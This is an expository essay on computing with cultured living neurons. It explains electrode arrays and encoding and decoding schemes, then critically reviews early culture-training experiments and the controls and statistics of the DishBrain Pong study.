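# Computing with living neurons: what cultured brain cells can do, and whether agency or consciousness requires a drive to survive

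## How living neurons are connected to a computer

Computing with living neurons means growing nerve cells on a chip, sending them information as small electrical pulses, and treating the pulses they fire in return as the output. Neuroscientists have kept neurons alive in dishes for decades, mostly to study how they develop and what goes wrong in disease. A smaller group of researchers has also used them for tasks such as steering a robot or moving the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first prototype to 2000, when a group connected neurons from a lamprey to a mobile robot. Cortical Labs, an Australian company that builds such systems, uses the term synthetic biological intelligence for goal-directed behaviour produced by neurons joined to a computer. Since 2023 some researchers have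 used the term organoid intelligence for computing with brain organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue.

Some people have claimed that these systems could lead to general intelligence, that the cells are agents, or that they might feel something. All of these claims depend on how much of the behaviour comes from the cells. When neurons in a dish play Pong, they only receive pulses and fire. Software determines what the pulses and the firing stand for in the game.

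### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside negative relative to the outside. Input from other cells pushes that voltage up or down. When it reaches a threshold, the cell fires. Sodium ions rush in, then potassium ions flow out more slowly and the voltage falls back. Neuroscientists call this an action potential, or spike. It lasts about two milliseconds or less. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* (Obien, Deligkaris and colleagues, 2015) puts its size at tens of millivolts inside the cell. A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information lies in when and how often it fires.

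Spikes travel along a neuron's output fibre, called the axon, to synapses, where the neuron passes signals to other neurons. At a typical synapse, the spike triggers the release of a chemical, often glutamate, which changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Some synapses make that neuron more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and stronger synapses have a larger effect.

Synaptic strength changes with use. A lasting change in how neurons respond to one another as a result of activity is called plasticity. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Hebb, the physiologist Jerzy Konorski and the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The best-known modern version of the rule is based on timing. A synapse tends to strengthen if the sending cell fires a few milliseconds before the receiving cell, and to weaken if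 the sending cell fires just after. The review *Presynaptic Ionotropic Receptors Controlling and Modulating the Rules for Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* describes the NMDA receptor, the molecule that detects when activity in the two cells coincides. A magnesium ion blocks the receptor's pore, which opens only when glutamate has arrived from the sending cell and the receiving cell's voltage has risen enough to expel the magnesium. Calcium then flows in and can start the changes that alter the synapse.

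Textbooks often describe spike-timing-dependent plasticity as a rule that rewards causality by strengthening a synapse that helped make the next cell fire. *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity rewards synchrony rather than causality* (Anisimova, van Bommel and colleagues, 2022) disputes that description. On either account the rule is local. It depends on what happens at one synapse within a few milliseconds, not on whether the paddle hit the ball. Anyone who wants to train a culture therefore has to find a pattern of stimulation that makes thousands of local changes add up to better play.

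Researchers can apply the timing rule directly. In *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation*, a study of rat cortical neurons between 11 and 31 days in the dish, they stimulated the sending site 2 milliseconds before the receiving site to strengthen a connection, and the receiving site 1 millisecond before the sending site to weaken one. For comparison, they also stimulated the receiving site alone.

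### Flat cultures and organoids

The living part is either a neuronal culture, which usually grows as a flat layer on the chip, or a brain organoid, a small ball of tissue whose cells go through some of the steps of brain development.

Early experimenters took neurons from the brains of rodent embryos, which requires killing animals for every batch. Many laboratories now start from human induced pluripotent stem cells, which are blood or skin cells from an adult donor, reset so that they can turn into other tissues. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) give further, practical reasons for the change in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, a review largely by staff of Cortical Labs. Rodent cultures typically last weeks and at best months, their neurons differ from human ones, and a stem-cell line can supply far more cells of a chosen type. Researchers can turn stem cells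 into neurons in two ways. They can add signalling molecules in sequence to imitate the embryo, which is slow and yields a mixture of neurons and supporting cells, or they can switch on a gene that turns the cells directly into neurons. The second method is quicker, but Kagan and colleagues warn that a nearly pure population of neurons may lack activity that arises only when several cell types interact.

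To make a flat culture, researchers separate the cells and scatter them over the chip, so no wiring from a brain survives and the neurons must grow new connections. According to *Neural Circuits on a Chip* (Hasan and Berdichevsky, 2016), over days or weeks the cells form randomly connected networks that fire in synchrony. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cultures of cortical neurons through their first five weeks and found that cell density strongly affected how the activity developed. Much of that activity comes in bursts, in which many cells fire together for a short time. *Early prediction of developing spontaneous activity in cultured neuronal networks* likewise reports that bursting and synchrony grow over roughly the first three weeks. This happens without any input, so a culture is already active and changing before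 anyone gives it a task.

Human cells take longer. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a joint study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. They turned stem cells into cortical neurons over 30 days, or into neurons of the hippocampus (a region important for memory) over 40, and froze them. For the mixed cultures, they thawed 100,000 of each kind and seeded them on a chip, in some cases over a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. They waited another 60 days before testing, so the cells grew for about three months in all. Human organoids are grown from the same stem cells by similar methods, so they also take months.

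Neurons in a dish need the feeding, warming and cleaning that a body normally provides. Zhou and colleagues kept theirs at 37°C in air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide and replaced half of the nutrient fluid three times a week. During the experiments the cells sat in the CL1, a commercial unit that combines chip, electronics and life support, where either staff changed the fluid by hand every day or a pump changed it. Changing the fluid by hand risks contamination, which is one reason Kagan and colleagues argue for automatic circulation with sensors for acidity and oxygen. Even with this care the cells age, and after two weeks a culture is a somewhat different network. Schottlender and colleagues call the material mortal, with a usual life of a couple of months, and list drift and sensitivity to starting conditions among its drawbacks.

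### What an electrode can pick up

An electrode array is a chip with many small electrodes that both stimulate the cells above them and record their firing. *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment* describes a common design with 60 round electrodes, each 30 micrometres across, set at 200-micrometre intervals in an eight-by-eight grid with the corners left out. The grid is about 1.4 millimetres on a side, so it would sit under only a small part of the cultures that Wagenaar and colleagues grew, which covered 30 to 75 square millimetres.

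An electrode records by measuring the voltage of the fluid around it. When a nearby neuron fires a spike, ions moving through its membrane disturb that voltage. Obien and colleagues put the disturbance at tens to hundreds of microvolts, up to a thousand times smaller than the same spike inside the cell, and say an electrode has to be within about 100 micrometres of the neuron to detect it. Software usually counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a set threshold.

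The fluid conducts electricity, so signals from all the nearby cells add together at the electrode. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* describes an example recorded from human brain tissue. Algorithms could tell neurons apart by the shape of their spikes if the cells lay within about 50 micrometres of the electrode. From there to about 140 micrometres, the spikes still stood out from the background noise but could not be traced to individual cells. Beyond that, they merged into the noise. In a culture with 1,000 neurons per square millimetre, which is within the range that Wagenaar and colleagues grew, about 8 neurons would lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode and about 60 within 140 micrometres, so one channel of data would combine the firing of many neurons.

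Stimulation is no more selective. The electrode delivers a brief pulse, normally in two phases of opposite sign so that the charge cancels and does less damage to metal and tissue. In *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, Wang, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out that the current spreads and activates a broad group of cells beyond the intended target. They add that arrays miss voltage changes below the firing threshold and cannot readily distinguish excitatory from inhibitory neurons. Even so, they credit arrays with some of the first demonstrations that patterned pulses can strengthen or weaken connections across a whole network.

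Stimulating the cells also interferes with recording from them. Obien and colleagues note that stimulation pulses are typically a thousand to ten thousand times larger than the signals the same chip records. In one of their examples, an electrode 18 micrometres from the stimulated one recorded nothing useful for about 4 milliseconds after the pulse. Engineers blank out or subtract this interference. If they do it badly, the software counts its own pulses as activity from the cells.

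Some chips now have more than 20,000 electrodes and can place several under a single cell, but they produce so much data that it is hard to process in real time. A flat chip also touches only the underside of a ball-shaped organoid, so laboratories are trying needles, meshes and flexible shells that wrap around the tissue. According to Kagan and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which device is best.

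### Encoding, response, decoding, feedback

Zhou and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a chain of functions:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is a piece of information about the task. The encoding, e, turns x into a schedule of which electrodes pulse and when. The culture's response, b, turns those pulses into spikes, and the decoding, d, turns the recorded spikes into an output y, such as a move in a game. Engineers write e and d and can make them do exactly the same thing every time, but b is noisy and depends on what has happened to the culture before.

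Their own task works as a numerical example. A simulated agent stands on a grid of six squares by six and has to find food by its smell. The sensor value x is −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. Encoding maps this range linearly onto a pulse rate. With a minimum of 4 pulses per second and a maximum of 40, one of the settings that did well, the rule is

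F(x) = 4 + 36 × (x + 1) / 2

so that "left" becomes 4 pulses per second, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right" becomes 40. At two seconds per move, that is 8, 44 or 80 pulses. Every electrode in one central region delivers the same train at the same time. The direction of the food is therefore present only in the rate, and in no way in the place where the pulses arrive.

Decoding turns the location of neural activity into an action. Software counts spikes in three regions at equal distances from the centre, which stand for turning left, moving forward and turning right. It compares each count with that region's usual level, and the region with the largest relative rise determines the action. Suppose, with invented figures, that the left, forward and right regions normally produce 50, 20 and 30 spikes in two seconds and now produce 55, 30 and 33. The agent moves forward because the forward region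 is 50 per cent above its usual level, while the other two are only 10 per cent above theirs, even though the left region fired most.

To play well, the tissue has to respond to different rates at the centre with activity at different places along the edge. There is no reason to expect a randomly wired network to do this correctly from the start, and with three actions, a random guess is right one time in three.

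Feedback is stimulation that follows an action and depends on its result. In this experiment, after a good move, one that reached the food or brought the agent nearer to the smell, the network received five regular bursts at 100 pulses per second. After a bad move, it received irregular pulses at randomly chosen electrodes. Both kinds of feedback lasted twice as long as the preceding move. The researchers hoped that regular input would stabilise whatever the network had just done and that irregular input would unsettle it. In the notation of the chain, feedback is meant to change b slightly before the next move.

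In a closed loop, the cells' output changes the input they receive next, while in an open loop the input does not depend on what the cells do. Kagan and colleagues argue that a network can learn a task only in a closed loop, because it needs some signal about the result of its output. Cells in an open loop may still change, but those changes are not linked to success. A closed loop does not guarantee learning, however. When the cells' output moves the agent, the next smell reading changes, which closes the loop even without feedback pulses and even if the culture learns nothing.

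### Did the cells change, or did the software do the work?

The score can rise during a session even if the cells have not learned, because the improvement can come from elsewhere in the chain. If a program keeps adjusting d, it may be getting better at reading a culture that has stayed the same. Reservoir computing openly relies on this, training only a simple readout of the cells' response. If a program adjusts e, it may be finding inputs to which the culture already responded in a useful way. And b can change for reasons unrelated to the task, since cultures age, tire and drift. If the game rewards activity of any kind, a culture that merely grows more excitable will appear to learn quickly.

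Zhou and colleagues address the first two possibilities by holding encoding, decoding and the feedback rule fixed during each trial, and conclude that any change in behaviour must come from the cells. This is a good design, but it doesn't hold everything fixed. The software remeasured each region's usual level of firing before every episode of play, so part of the decoding changed with the culture. They also chose their settings by searching 1,296 combinations of encoding parameters. The cells may well have produced the changes within a trial, but the search contributed to the final score.

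Three controls help to separate the cells' share from the rest.

In the no-cell control, the experimenter runs the whole apparatus on a dish of nutrient fluid without neurons. Any improvement is then due to the software or to stray current from the stimulating electrodes. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the decoded action matched the one the smell called for. In dishes without neurons, it matched at most about 10 per cent of the time, with hardly any trend. Random guessing would match 33 per cent of the time, so an empty dish and a random player are separate baselines, and a culture should beat both. The team also compared its cultures with simulated random spikes and with replayed recordings of spontaneous activity.

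In **shuffled decoding**, the experimenter reassigns the regions to the wrong actions. If the score does not drop, the particular pattern of firing did not matter. With the true assignment, the best 1 per cent of configurations went from 39 per cent correct in the first of five episodes to 53 per cent in the last, with nearly all of the gain in the fifth. When Zhou and colleagues decoded the same recordings under shuffled assignments, the average stayed close to chance and the upward trend disappeared. The shuffle that swapped left and right but kept "forward" unchanged preserved part of the trend, because the cultures had mainly improved at moving forward at the right moments. The comparison is biased towards the true assignment, since the recordings came from configurations that had scored well under it. This bias makes the difference in average score less impressive, but it does not so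 easily explain a rise over time. The team also says that the best settings produced learning in other cultures, in later sessions.

In a no-feedback control, the cells play the game with the same sensory input but never receive the pulses that mark success or failure. If they improve anyway, age or prolonged stimulation is enough to explain the improvement. A stricter control delivers the same number of feedback pulses at times unrelated to what the cells did, which removes the information in the feedback without changing the amount of stimulation. Zhou and colleagues report neither control. Their evidence that the tissue changed is fairly strong, but it doesn't show whether the feedback caused the change.

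## Early attempts to train cultures, 2001 to 2015

The best-known early method for training a culture comes from Shahaf and Marom's *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (2001). They stimulated a network of rat neurons until it gave a response they had chosen in advance, then stopped stimulating it for a while. They used no feedback pulses. Over many repetitions, the response came sooner. Much of the later work and many of the doubts started from this experiment.

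### Stopping the pulses as a reward

Shahaf and Marom picked one place to stimulate and another to record from. They wanted the cells at the recording site to fire about 50 milliseconds after a pulse, which those cells seldom did at first. A computer delivered a pulse every one to three seconds and checked for the response after each one. It stopped when the response came, or after ten minutes without it, and began the next cycle five minutes later. Shahaf and Marom plotted the number of pulses needed in each cycle and called the result a learning curve. A falling curve meant that the culture was responding after fewer pulses.

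Marom explained how silence could work as a reward with what he called the stimulus regulation principle. In his account, the pulses keep disturbing the network's connections, so its responses keep changing. When the pulses stop, so does the disturbance, and the connections that produced the right response stay in place without the cells needing to register success. *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, a later modelling paper, points out how general this would be, since the network starts out random and the experimenter can choose the input site, the output site and the response.

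The result proved hard to repeat. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, made the most careful attempt. They looked for a recording electrode that responded to about one pulse in ten, and ended each cycle when it had responded to at least two of the last ten pulses. They began 16 experiments. In three they found no suitable recording electrode, and in three more the whole network soon stopped responding well to the pulses. That left ten:

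- In five, the number of pulses fell over roughly the first 14 cycles, rose again around cycle 20 and later settled at a low level.
- In three, the number was low from the start and stayed low.
- In two, it fluctuated wildly without a trend.

On average the curve fell, and its first ten cycles looked much like Shahaf and Marom's. But they had published only the first 10 to 12 cycles, so a later rise would not have shown. Le Feber and colleagues noticed a similar rise, around cycle 18, in an average of 16 experiments that Marom and Shahaf published afterwards.

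The three experiments with short cycles from the start are hard to count as learning. A culture that never changes, and responds to each pulse independently with a probability of one in ten, will still respond to at least two of its first ten pulses about 26 per cent of the time. A short cycle is therefore weak evidence of learning without a trend across many cycles. Le Feber and colleagues acknowledge that a network may produce the right output in the first cycle by chance.

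There is better evidence that the link between the response and the end of stimulation mattered. According to le Feber and colleagues, Shahaf and Marom found no falling curve when they ran the procedure without feedback. Le Feber's team also measured which electrodes tended to fire in sequence during spontaneous activity, before and after about five hours of training. Training significantly changed the strength of 65 per cent of these statistical connections, compared with 35 per cent after pulses at random electrodes and 34 per cent after no stimulation.

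Le Feber and colleagues conclude that the adaptive character of the training caused the extra change. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The training pulses always came through one electrode, which they had selected because it set off bursts across the network, while the random pulses came through all the electrodes in turn. The researchers suspect that bursts, rather than pulses, alter the connections, so the trained cultures may have changed more because they had more bursts. The connections also changed in the two experiments that showed no learning trend, so training can alter a network's connections without producing the response the experimenter wants.

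### A search that mostly found drift

In the late 1990s, before Shahaf and Marom's work, a Japanese group including Yasuhiko Jimbo found that trains of rapid pulses had a lasting effect on how cultures responded to later test pulses. In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* (2006), Wagenaar, Pine and Potter tried to produce such changes reliably, as a first step towards studying learning, but largely failed in 112 experiments on 18 cultures.

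Their most important addition was a control hour. They recorded for one hour (control), then for a second hour (baseline), then applied the stimulation that was supposed to change the network, and then recorded for a third hour (post). For any measure N, such as the number of bursts or the response to a test pulse, they compared two differences:

change around the stimulation = |N(post) − N(baseline)|

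spontaneous change = |N(baseline) − N(control)|

The difference between control and baseline, when nobody had done anything to the culture, was often as large as the difference between baseline and post. Without the control hour, many of the experiments would have looked like successes, because the difference between baseline and post was often much larger than the variation from one test pulse to the next, which is the usual sign of a real effect.

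In one series of experiments, Wagenaar and colleagues applied strong volleys of pulses and looked for changes in spontaneous bursting. One of the 28 experiments gave a significant result, but one or two would be expected to do so by chance at the conventional 5 per cent threshold. In another series, they sent test pulses to each of 59 electrodes in turn. After a train of rapid pulses, the responses to some test electrodes had risen at nearly all recording sites, and the responses to others had fallen. Jimbo's group had reported this pattern as plasticity, but Wagenaar's group found it equally strong in the hours before the train.

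They traced the pattern to chance bursts. In a typical experiment, a test pulse evoked between 10 and 100 spikes across the array if it did not set off a burst, and often more than 500 if it did. Suppose an ordinary response is 50 spikes and a burst is 1,000, and that 4 of the 20 pulses to one electrode set off bursts in the first hour. The average response is then 240 spikes. If 5 pulses set off bursts in the next hour, the average is about 288, a rise of 20 per cent. Because a burst involves the whole network, the rise appears at nearly every recording site and looks like a coordinated strengthening of one pathway. In the actual data, a single burst was enough to create one of these apparent changes.

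Only one procedure produced more change than drift did. The researchers repeatedly stimulated two electrodes 5 milliseconds apart. Afterwards, the response to the leading electrode was slightly stronger and the response to the following one slightly weaker, as expected from the timing rule for synapses. The team originally reported that this had worked in cultures whose bursting they had suppressed with scattered background pulses, and took the result as support for the idea that controlling bursts is the key to plasticity. In a *Correction* (2007), they explained that they had confused the codes of two datasets and that the successful cultures had instead received extra magnesium. They withdrew the paragraph that argued for burst control. Magnesium does reduce bursting, but it also partly blocks the NMDA receptor, on which this kind of plasticity normally depends, so the one positive result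 is harder to interpret.

Wagenaar and colleagues deliberately left out the method that stops stimulation after a correct response, so their study is not a failed replication of Shahaf and Marom's work. They also grew their cultures at about 2,500 cells per square millimetre, whereas several of the groups with positive results had counted between 120 and 300. Dense cultures might burst so much that the bursting undoes any change, or their synapses might already be as strong as they can get. Still, the study shows that a before-and-after comparison is not enough.

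### Simulated animals, robots and a flight simulator

Steve Potter, who co-wrote that study, thought cultures might behave differently if they had something like a body. His laboratory connected them to animats, which are simulated animals, and to hybrots, which are robots partly controlled by living neurons. Thomas DeMarse, Potter and colleagues described an early version in 2001.

This closed loop worked, but it was not yet a learning experiment. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) write in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* that some cultures in earlier work controlled an animat or a robot without any specifically defined goal, so they had no task to improve at. Other animats avoided obstacles or followed objects, but did so "deterministically and without learning". For example, suppose that a culture always fires more when two pulses arrive close together.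 An engineer can encode the distance to an object as the gap between pulses and decode heavy firing as forward movement. The robot will then approach objects from its first minute and never improve, because the cells contribute a fixed reflex that the engineer's encoding and decoding make useful.

The flight simulator is a less clear case. In 2005 DeMarse and Karl Dockendorf used a culture of rat cortical neurons to keep a simulated aircraft straight and level. The strength of the culture's responses served as a set of adjustable weights that determined how strongly the controls corrected an error in pitch or roll. They then applied rapid pulses to move those weights towards values that worked. This goes beyond a fixed reflex because the training was meant to alter the cells. But the experimenters' program decided when and how to alter them, and it already contained the basic plan of control,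 with the cells supplying the adjustable part. Wagenaar and colleagues often found that rapid pulses changed responses no more than drift did, so showing that the pulses had set the weights would also require a control for drift.

Two studies from 2008 went further. In one, Chao, Bakkum and Potter used no living cells. They simulated 1,000 neurons with 50,000 synapses, most of them subject to the timing rule, and placed 60 virtual electrodes among the neurons. The animat had to move to the centre of a circle and stay there.

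1. Every five seconds, the network received a sequence of three pulses that depended on which quarter of the circle the animat was in.
2. The program took the spikes from the next 100 milliseconds, found the average position of the firing on the electrode grid and converted that position into a movement.
3. If the animat moved inward, the network received random background pulses, which the researchers used to keep its synapses stable.
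4. If the animat moved outward, the network received a training pattern: pulses at two electrodes, repeated with a particular delay between them.

For each quarter, the program started with 660 possible training patterns, from 60 electrodes and 11 delays. If a pattern improved the next movement, the program added a copy to the pool, which made that pattern more likely to be chosen again. If the pattern made the movement worse, the program removed it. The program was therefore learning too, about which pulses had useful effects on this network.

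The animat's initial success was also due to how the researchers set up the decoding. Before each run, they measured the network's average response in each quarter and set the conversion so that this response would move the animat inward. The animat also recovered after they changed the sensory mapping, which was a better test because the simulated synapses had to adapt, though with a great deal of help from the program that chose the pulses.

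That same year, the three researchers, led by Bakkum, tried the approach on living cortical networks. Within tens of minutes, the cultures reached target patterns of activity, and they needed fewer and fewer training pulses to behave correctly. The researchers also replayed a training sequence that had accompanied successful learning, but delivered it regardless of the culture's performance. The replay produced neither the desired behaviour nor detectable plasticity, so the amount and pattern of stimulation do not by themselves explain the improvement.

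This is a strong control, close to what one would want for testing the feedback in more recent work, but it doesn't quite show that the cells learned from success and failure. During training, the program picked pulses that suited the network's state at that moment. The network was in a different state during the replay, so the same pulses may no longer have suited it. The experiment supports the claim that the cells and program learned as a combined system, but it is harder to say how much of the learning happened in the cells.

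### Separating two mixed signals

Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) dropped the goal and the feedback. They asked whether a culture could perform blind source separation, which means recovering the original signals from mixtures without knowing how they were mixed. Following one voice in a noisy room is a similar task.

Two hidden sources, A and B, switched on and off at random. The cells never received either one directly. Instead, the researchers stimulated them through 32 electrodes, divided into two halves. At each step, every electrode in the first half had a three-quarters chance of copying source A and a one-quarter chance of copying source B. The second half had the reverse chances. The table gives the average number of electrodes that would pulse.

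| Sources switched on | Pulses in the half that mostly copies A | Pulses in the half that mostly copies B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| A only | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| B only | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Both | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

A neuron that only follows a nearby electrode responds to both sources, though more often to one of them. After many repetitions, some neurons responded mainly when source A was on, whether or not B was on, and others responded the same way to B. General drift does not easily explain this, because a culture that had only become more excitable would respond more to both sources. These neurons instead became more selective, some for A and others for B.

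Synapses can learn this way by following a local rule that strengthens connections between cells active at the same time. The electrodes that mostly copy A tend to pulse together, and synapses can pick up that regularity without any information about success. The researchers also argued that the networks changed as predicted by Karl Friston's free energy principle, the theory that self-organizing systems act and adapt to keep their sensory input predictable. The cultures' activity did not affect the stimulation they received, so the experiment is evidence that cultures can learn the structure of a signal, but it did not test whether they can learn to pursue a goal.

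### What was established before 2022

In 2006 Wagenaar and colleagues called it controversial whether cortical cultures learn at all, and they knew of no independent, peer-reviewed confirmation of the positive results. That position was harder to defend by 2015, because Le Feber's team had reproduced the falling curve on average, Bakkum's replay had shown that the timing of training pulses mattered, and the experiments with mixed signals had shown a selective change that drift doesn't readily produce.

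*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits cultures with "robust capabilities for learning and memory formation". "Robust" seems too strong for these early experiments on goal-directed learning. One method gave a clear learning curve in only five of ten selected experiments, so an engineer could not rely on it, and the most capable system depended on a program that was itself searching for useful pulses. Before the Pong experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), researchers had reasonable evidence that stimulation could push a culture towards a simple chosen response, but no dependable way to teach a new culture a task.

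## The Pong experiment and its explanation

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* describes an experiment by Brett Kagan and others at Cortical Labs, working with Karl Friston and several university laboratories. The team connected mouse and human neurons to a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle at one wall has to hit a ball bouncing around a box, and called the system DishBrain. They reported that the cultures improved within a 20-minute session. Using Friston's free energy principle, they argued that the cells came to hit the ball because missing it brought input they could not predict. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

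The team also described the work as the first to establish goal-directed learning in a dish, but Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* (2022) credits Steve Potter's group with reporting such learning in its 2008 experiments on rat neurons. Yaron and colleagues likewise list the Pong study as one of a series that goes back to Potter's animats. Two things about the study were new, however. The team used human neurons as well as mouse neurons, and it gave every culture the same feedback under the same rule instead of having a program search for helpful pulses during training.

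### The chip and the rules

The chip has about 26,000 electrodes, and the software reads 1,024 of them at a time. The team plated roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each chip. Mouse cultures were ready after about 10 days and most human ones after about 80. Cells did not survive more than an hour and a half of testing, probably because the fluid warmed up and evaporated, so sessions had to be short.

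Eight electrodes in a sensory area signaled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate encoded its distance, rising from 4 pulses per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's wall.

The software divided the electrodes outside the sensory area into four motor regions. Firing in two of them moved the paddle up, and firing in the other two moved it down. Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the spikes and moved the paddle in the direction of the more active pair. Few cultures fire equally in all regions, so the software also scaled each side's activity relative to a target of 20 spikes per second. Without this scaling, a culture that fired more on one side would have driven the paddle to one end of the wall and kept it there.

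Feedback depended on what the paddle did:

- After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and the game went on.
- After a miss, pulses arrived at randomly chosen electrodes and times for four seconds, at about 5 per second and twice the usual voltage. A pause of about four seconds followed, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.

The team had to fix a fault before these results could count as evidence. In a pilot study, a program chose among six ways of assigning the motor regions, favouring those that returned more balls. On chips without cells, it should have chosen each layout about 17 per cent of the time, but it chose the simplest one 22 per cent of the time. That layout was the most open to interference from the stimulating electrodes. The team found that its filter was failing and the software was counting some of its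 own pulses as spikes. They replaced the filter with one that ignored all motor recordings whenever the system sent a pulse.

For the main experiment, the researchers used the layout that the program had selected most often on chips with cells, 19 per cent of the time. So the layout was also the result of a search, though the search selected it only slightly more often than other layouts.

### The scores

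The main comparison covers 399 sessions. The team scored each session by its average rally length (hits divided by misses) and compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. The supplementary tables of *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* give the averages.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Drawn from | Rally length, minutes 0–5 | Rally length, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
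| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.674 | 1.129 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.780 | 1.020 |
| Chip with nutrient fluid only | 80 | 6 chips | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Simulated random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.832 | 0.801 |
| Neurons at rest, receiving no pulses | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.765 | 0.815 |

A rally length of 1.129 means that human cultures returned roughly 53 per cent of balls, up from about 40 per cent. The chips with only fluid returned about 47 per cent throughout. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), summed up the performance as "Better than chance, but otherwise not very well."

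Both kinds of culture started below the fluid-only chips, and for the human cultures the gap was statistically significant. About half of each group's improvement only brought it up to the fluid-only chips' starting level. The team suggests that the human cells may have controlled the paddle badly at first or may have been exploring, but there is little evidence of exploration. Neurons at rest, with no ball to respond to, also scored low, so a simpler guess is that the spontaneous activity of living tissue controls the paddle poorly. This fits the team's correlations, in which cultures whose two motor sides fired unequally played worse and the most lopsided never beat the controls.

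Human cultures rose above the level of an empty chip by 0.257, though, and mouse cultures by 0.148. If they had only stopped a behavior that hurt their play, they should have risen no further than that level. The excess is the part of the result that is hardest to explain without some useful link between the ball's position and the paddle's movement.

The cultures also improved on two other measures. The share of balls missed straight from the serve fell from 54.5 to 48.2 per cent in human cultures and from 53.4 to 49.9 per cent in mouse cultures. The share of rallies with more than three hits rose from 4.4 to 10.6 per cent in human cultures and from 7.3 to 12.2 per cent in mouse cultures. In the later period, however, human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies than chips with only fluid (10.6 against 9.3 per cent), and mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer serves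 than those chips.

The team also ruled out an obvious alternative explanation, that stimulated cells hit the ball more often only because they move the paddle more. The simulated noise moved the paddle further than any culture did, but this did not improve its performance.

### How many experiments is 399 sessions?

The 138 sessions with human cells came from 11 cultures, so each culture played about 12 times on average. The team's tests treated every session as an independent observation, but sessions from the same culture are probably more alike than sessions from different cultures. For example, a culture that fires evenly on both sides one day will probably do so the next, and the team found that even firing was associated with longer rallies.

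Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of sessions = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of sessions, m is the number per culture, and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture. If ρ were 0.3, an ordinary value chosen for illustration, the 138 human sessions would carry about as much information as 138 / 4.45, or 31, independent sessions. If ρwere 1, they would carry exactly as much as 11 independent sessions.

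The correction roughly halves the t-values (each difference divided by its standard error). For the late advantage over fluid-only chips, the t-value would fall from 5.9 to about 2.8 for human cultures and from 3.7 to below 2 for mouse cultures. The mouse result would no longer be convincing, particularly because the team was making ten such comparisons at once. The evidence for improvement within sessions would remain stronger, with t-values falling from 10.4 to around 5 for human cultures and from 6.2 to around 3 for mouse cultures. Each culture also serves as its own baseline in the within-session comparison, so lasting differences between cultures matter less.

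So it seems fairly clear that the cultures got better at the game during a session. It is less clear whether mouse cultures ended up playing better than an empty chip, and the evidence that human cells outperform mouse cells is weaker still. That claim rests on a p-value of 0.046, calculated by treating sessions as independent, and it compares human cultures almost three months old with mouse cultures that began testing at around 10 days. The team calls this finding preliminary.

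The team did not randomise the experiments or hide the conditions from the people running them, arguing that a controlled set-up left no room for experimenter bias. They did hide the conditions where possible before the final analysis. Two authors disclosed in the 2021 preprint of *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that they were employees of Cortical Labs with an interest in related patents. These are reasons to want a replication by another laboratory, though they do not make the result wrong.

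### Does the feedback matter?

The team ran a second experiment of 486 sessions to find out what the feedback contributed. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days under one of three conditions. This time the team compared each score with the same culture's score at rest.

- **Stimulus** (27 cultures): the feedback described above, with the burst after hits and random pulses after misses. Over the last fifteen minutes, rally length was 43 per cent above rest.
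- **Silent** (17 cultures): no pulses at all for the same length of time after a miss, followed by the random restart. The team also left out the burst after hits. Rally length was 21 per cent above rest.
- **No feedback** (15 cultures): the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on. The pulses showing its position continued, and the software still counted the miss. Rally length was 8 per cent above rest.

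Only the first group improved significantly during a session. The team concludes that cultures cannot learn from information about the ball alone and also need feedback.

The ordering fits the idea that feedback mattered, but other results make it harder to interpret. The team ran the standard feedback on chips carrying human kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, and on chips with only fluid. Scores were 19 per cent above rest for the kidney cells and 14 per cent for the fluid, compared with 45 per cent for neurons in the same analysis. Something in the apparatus therefore produces a gain of 14 to 19 per cent without neurons, perhaps stray current that still gets through the filter. The 21 per cent gain in the silent condition is hardly higher. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate analyses, but I would not conclude much from the advantage of silence over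 no feedback.

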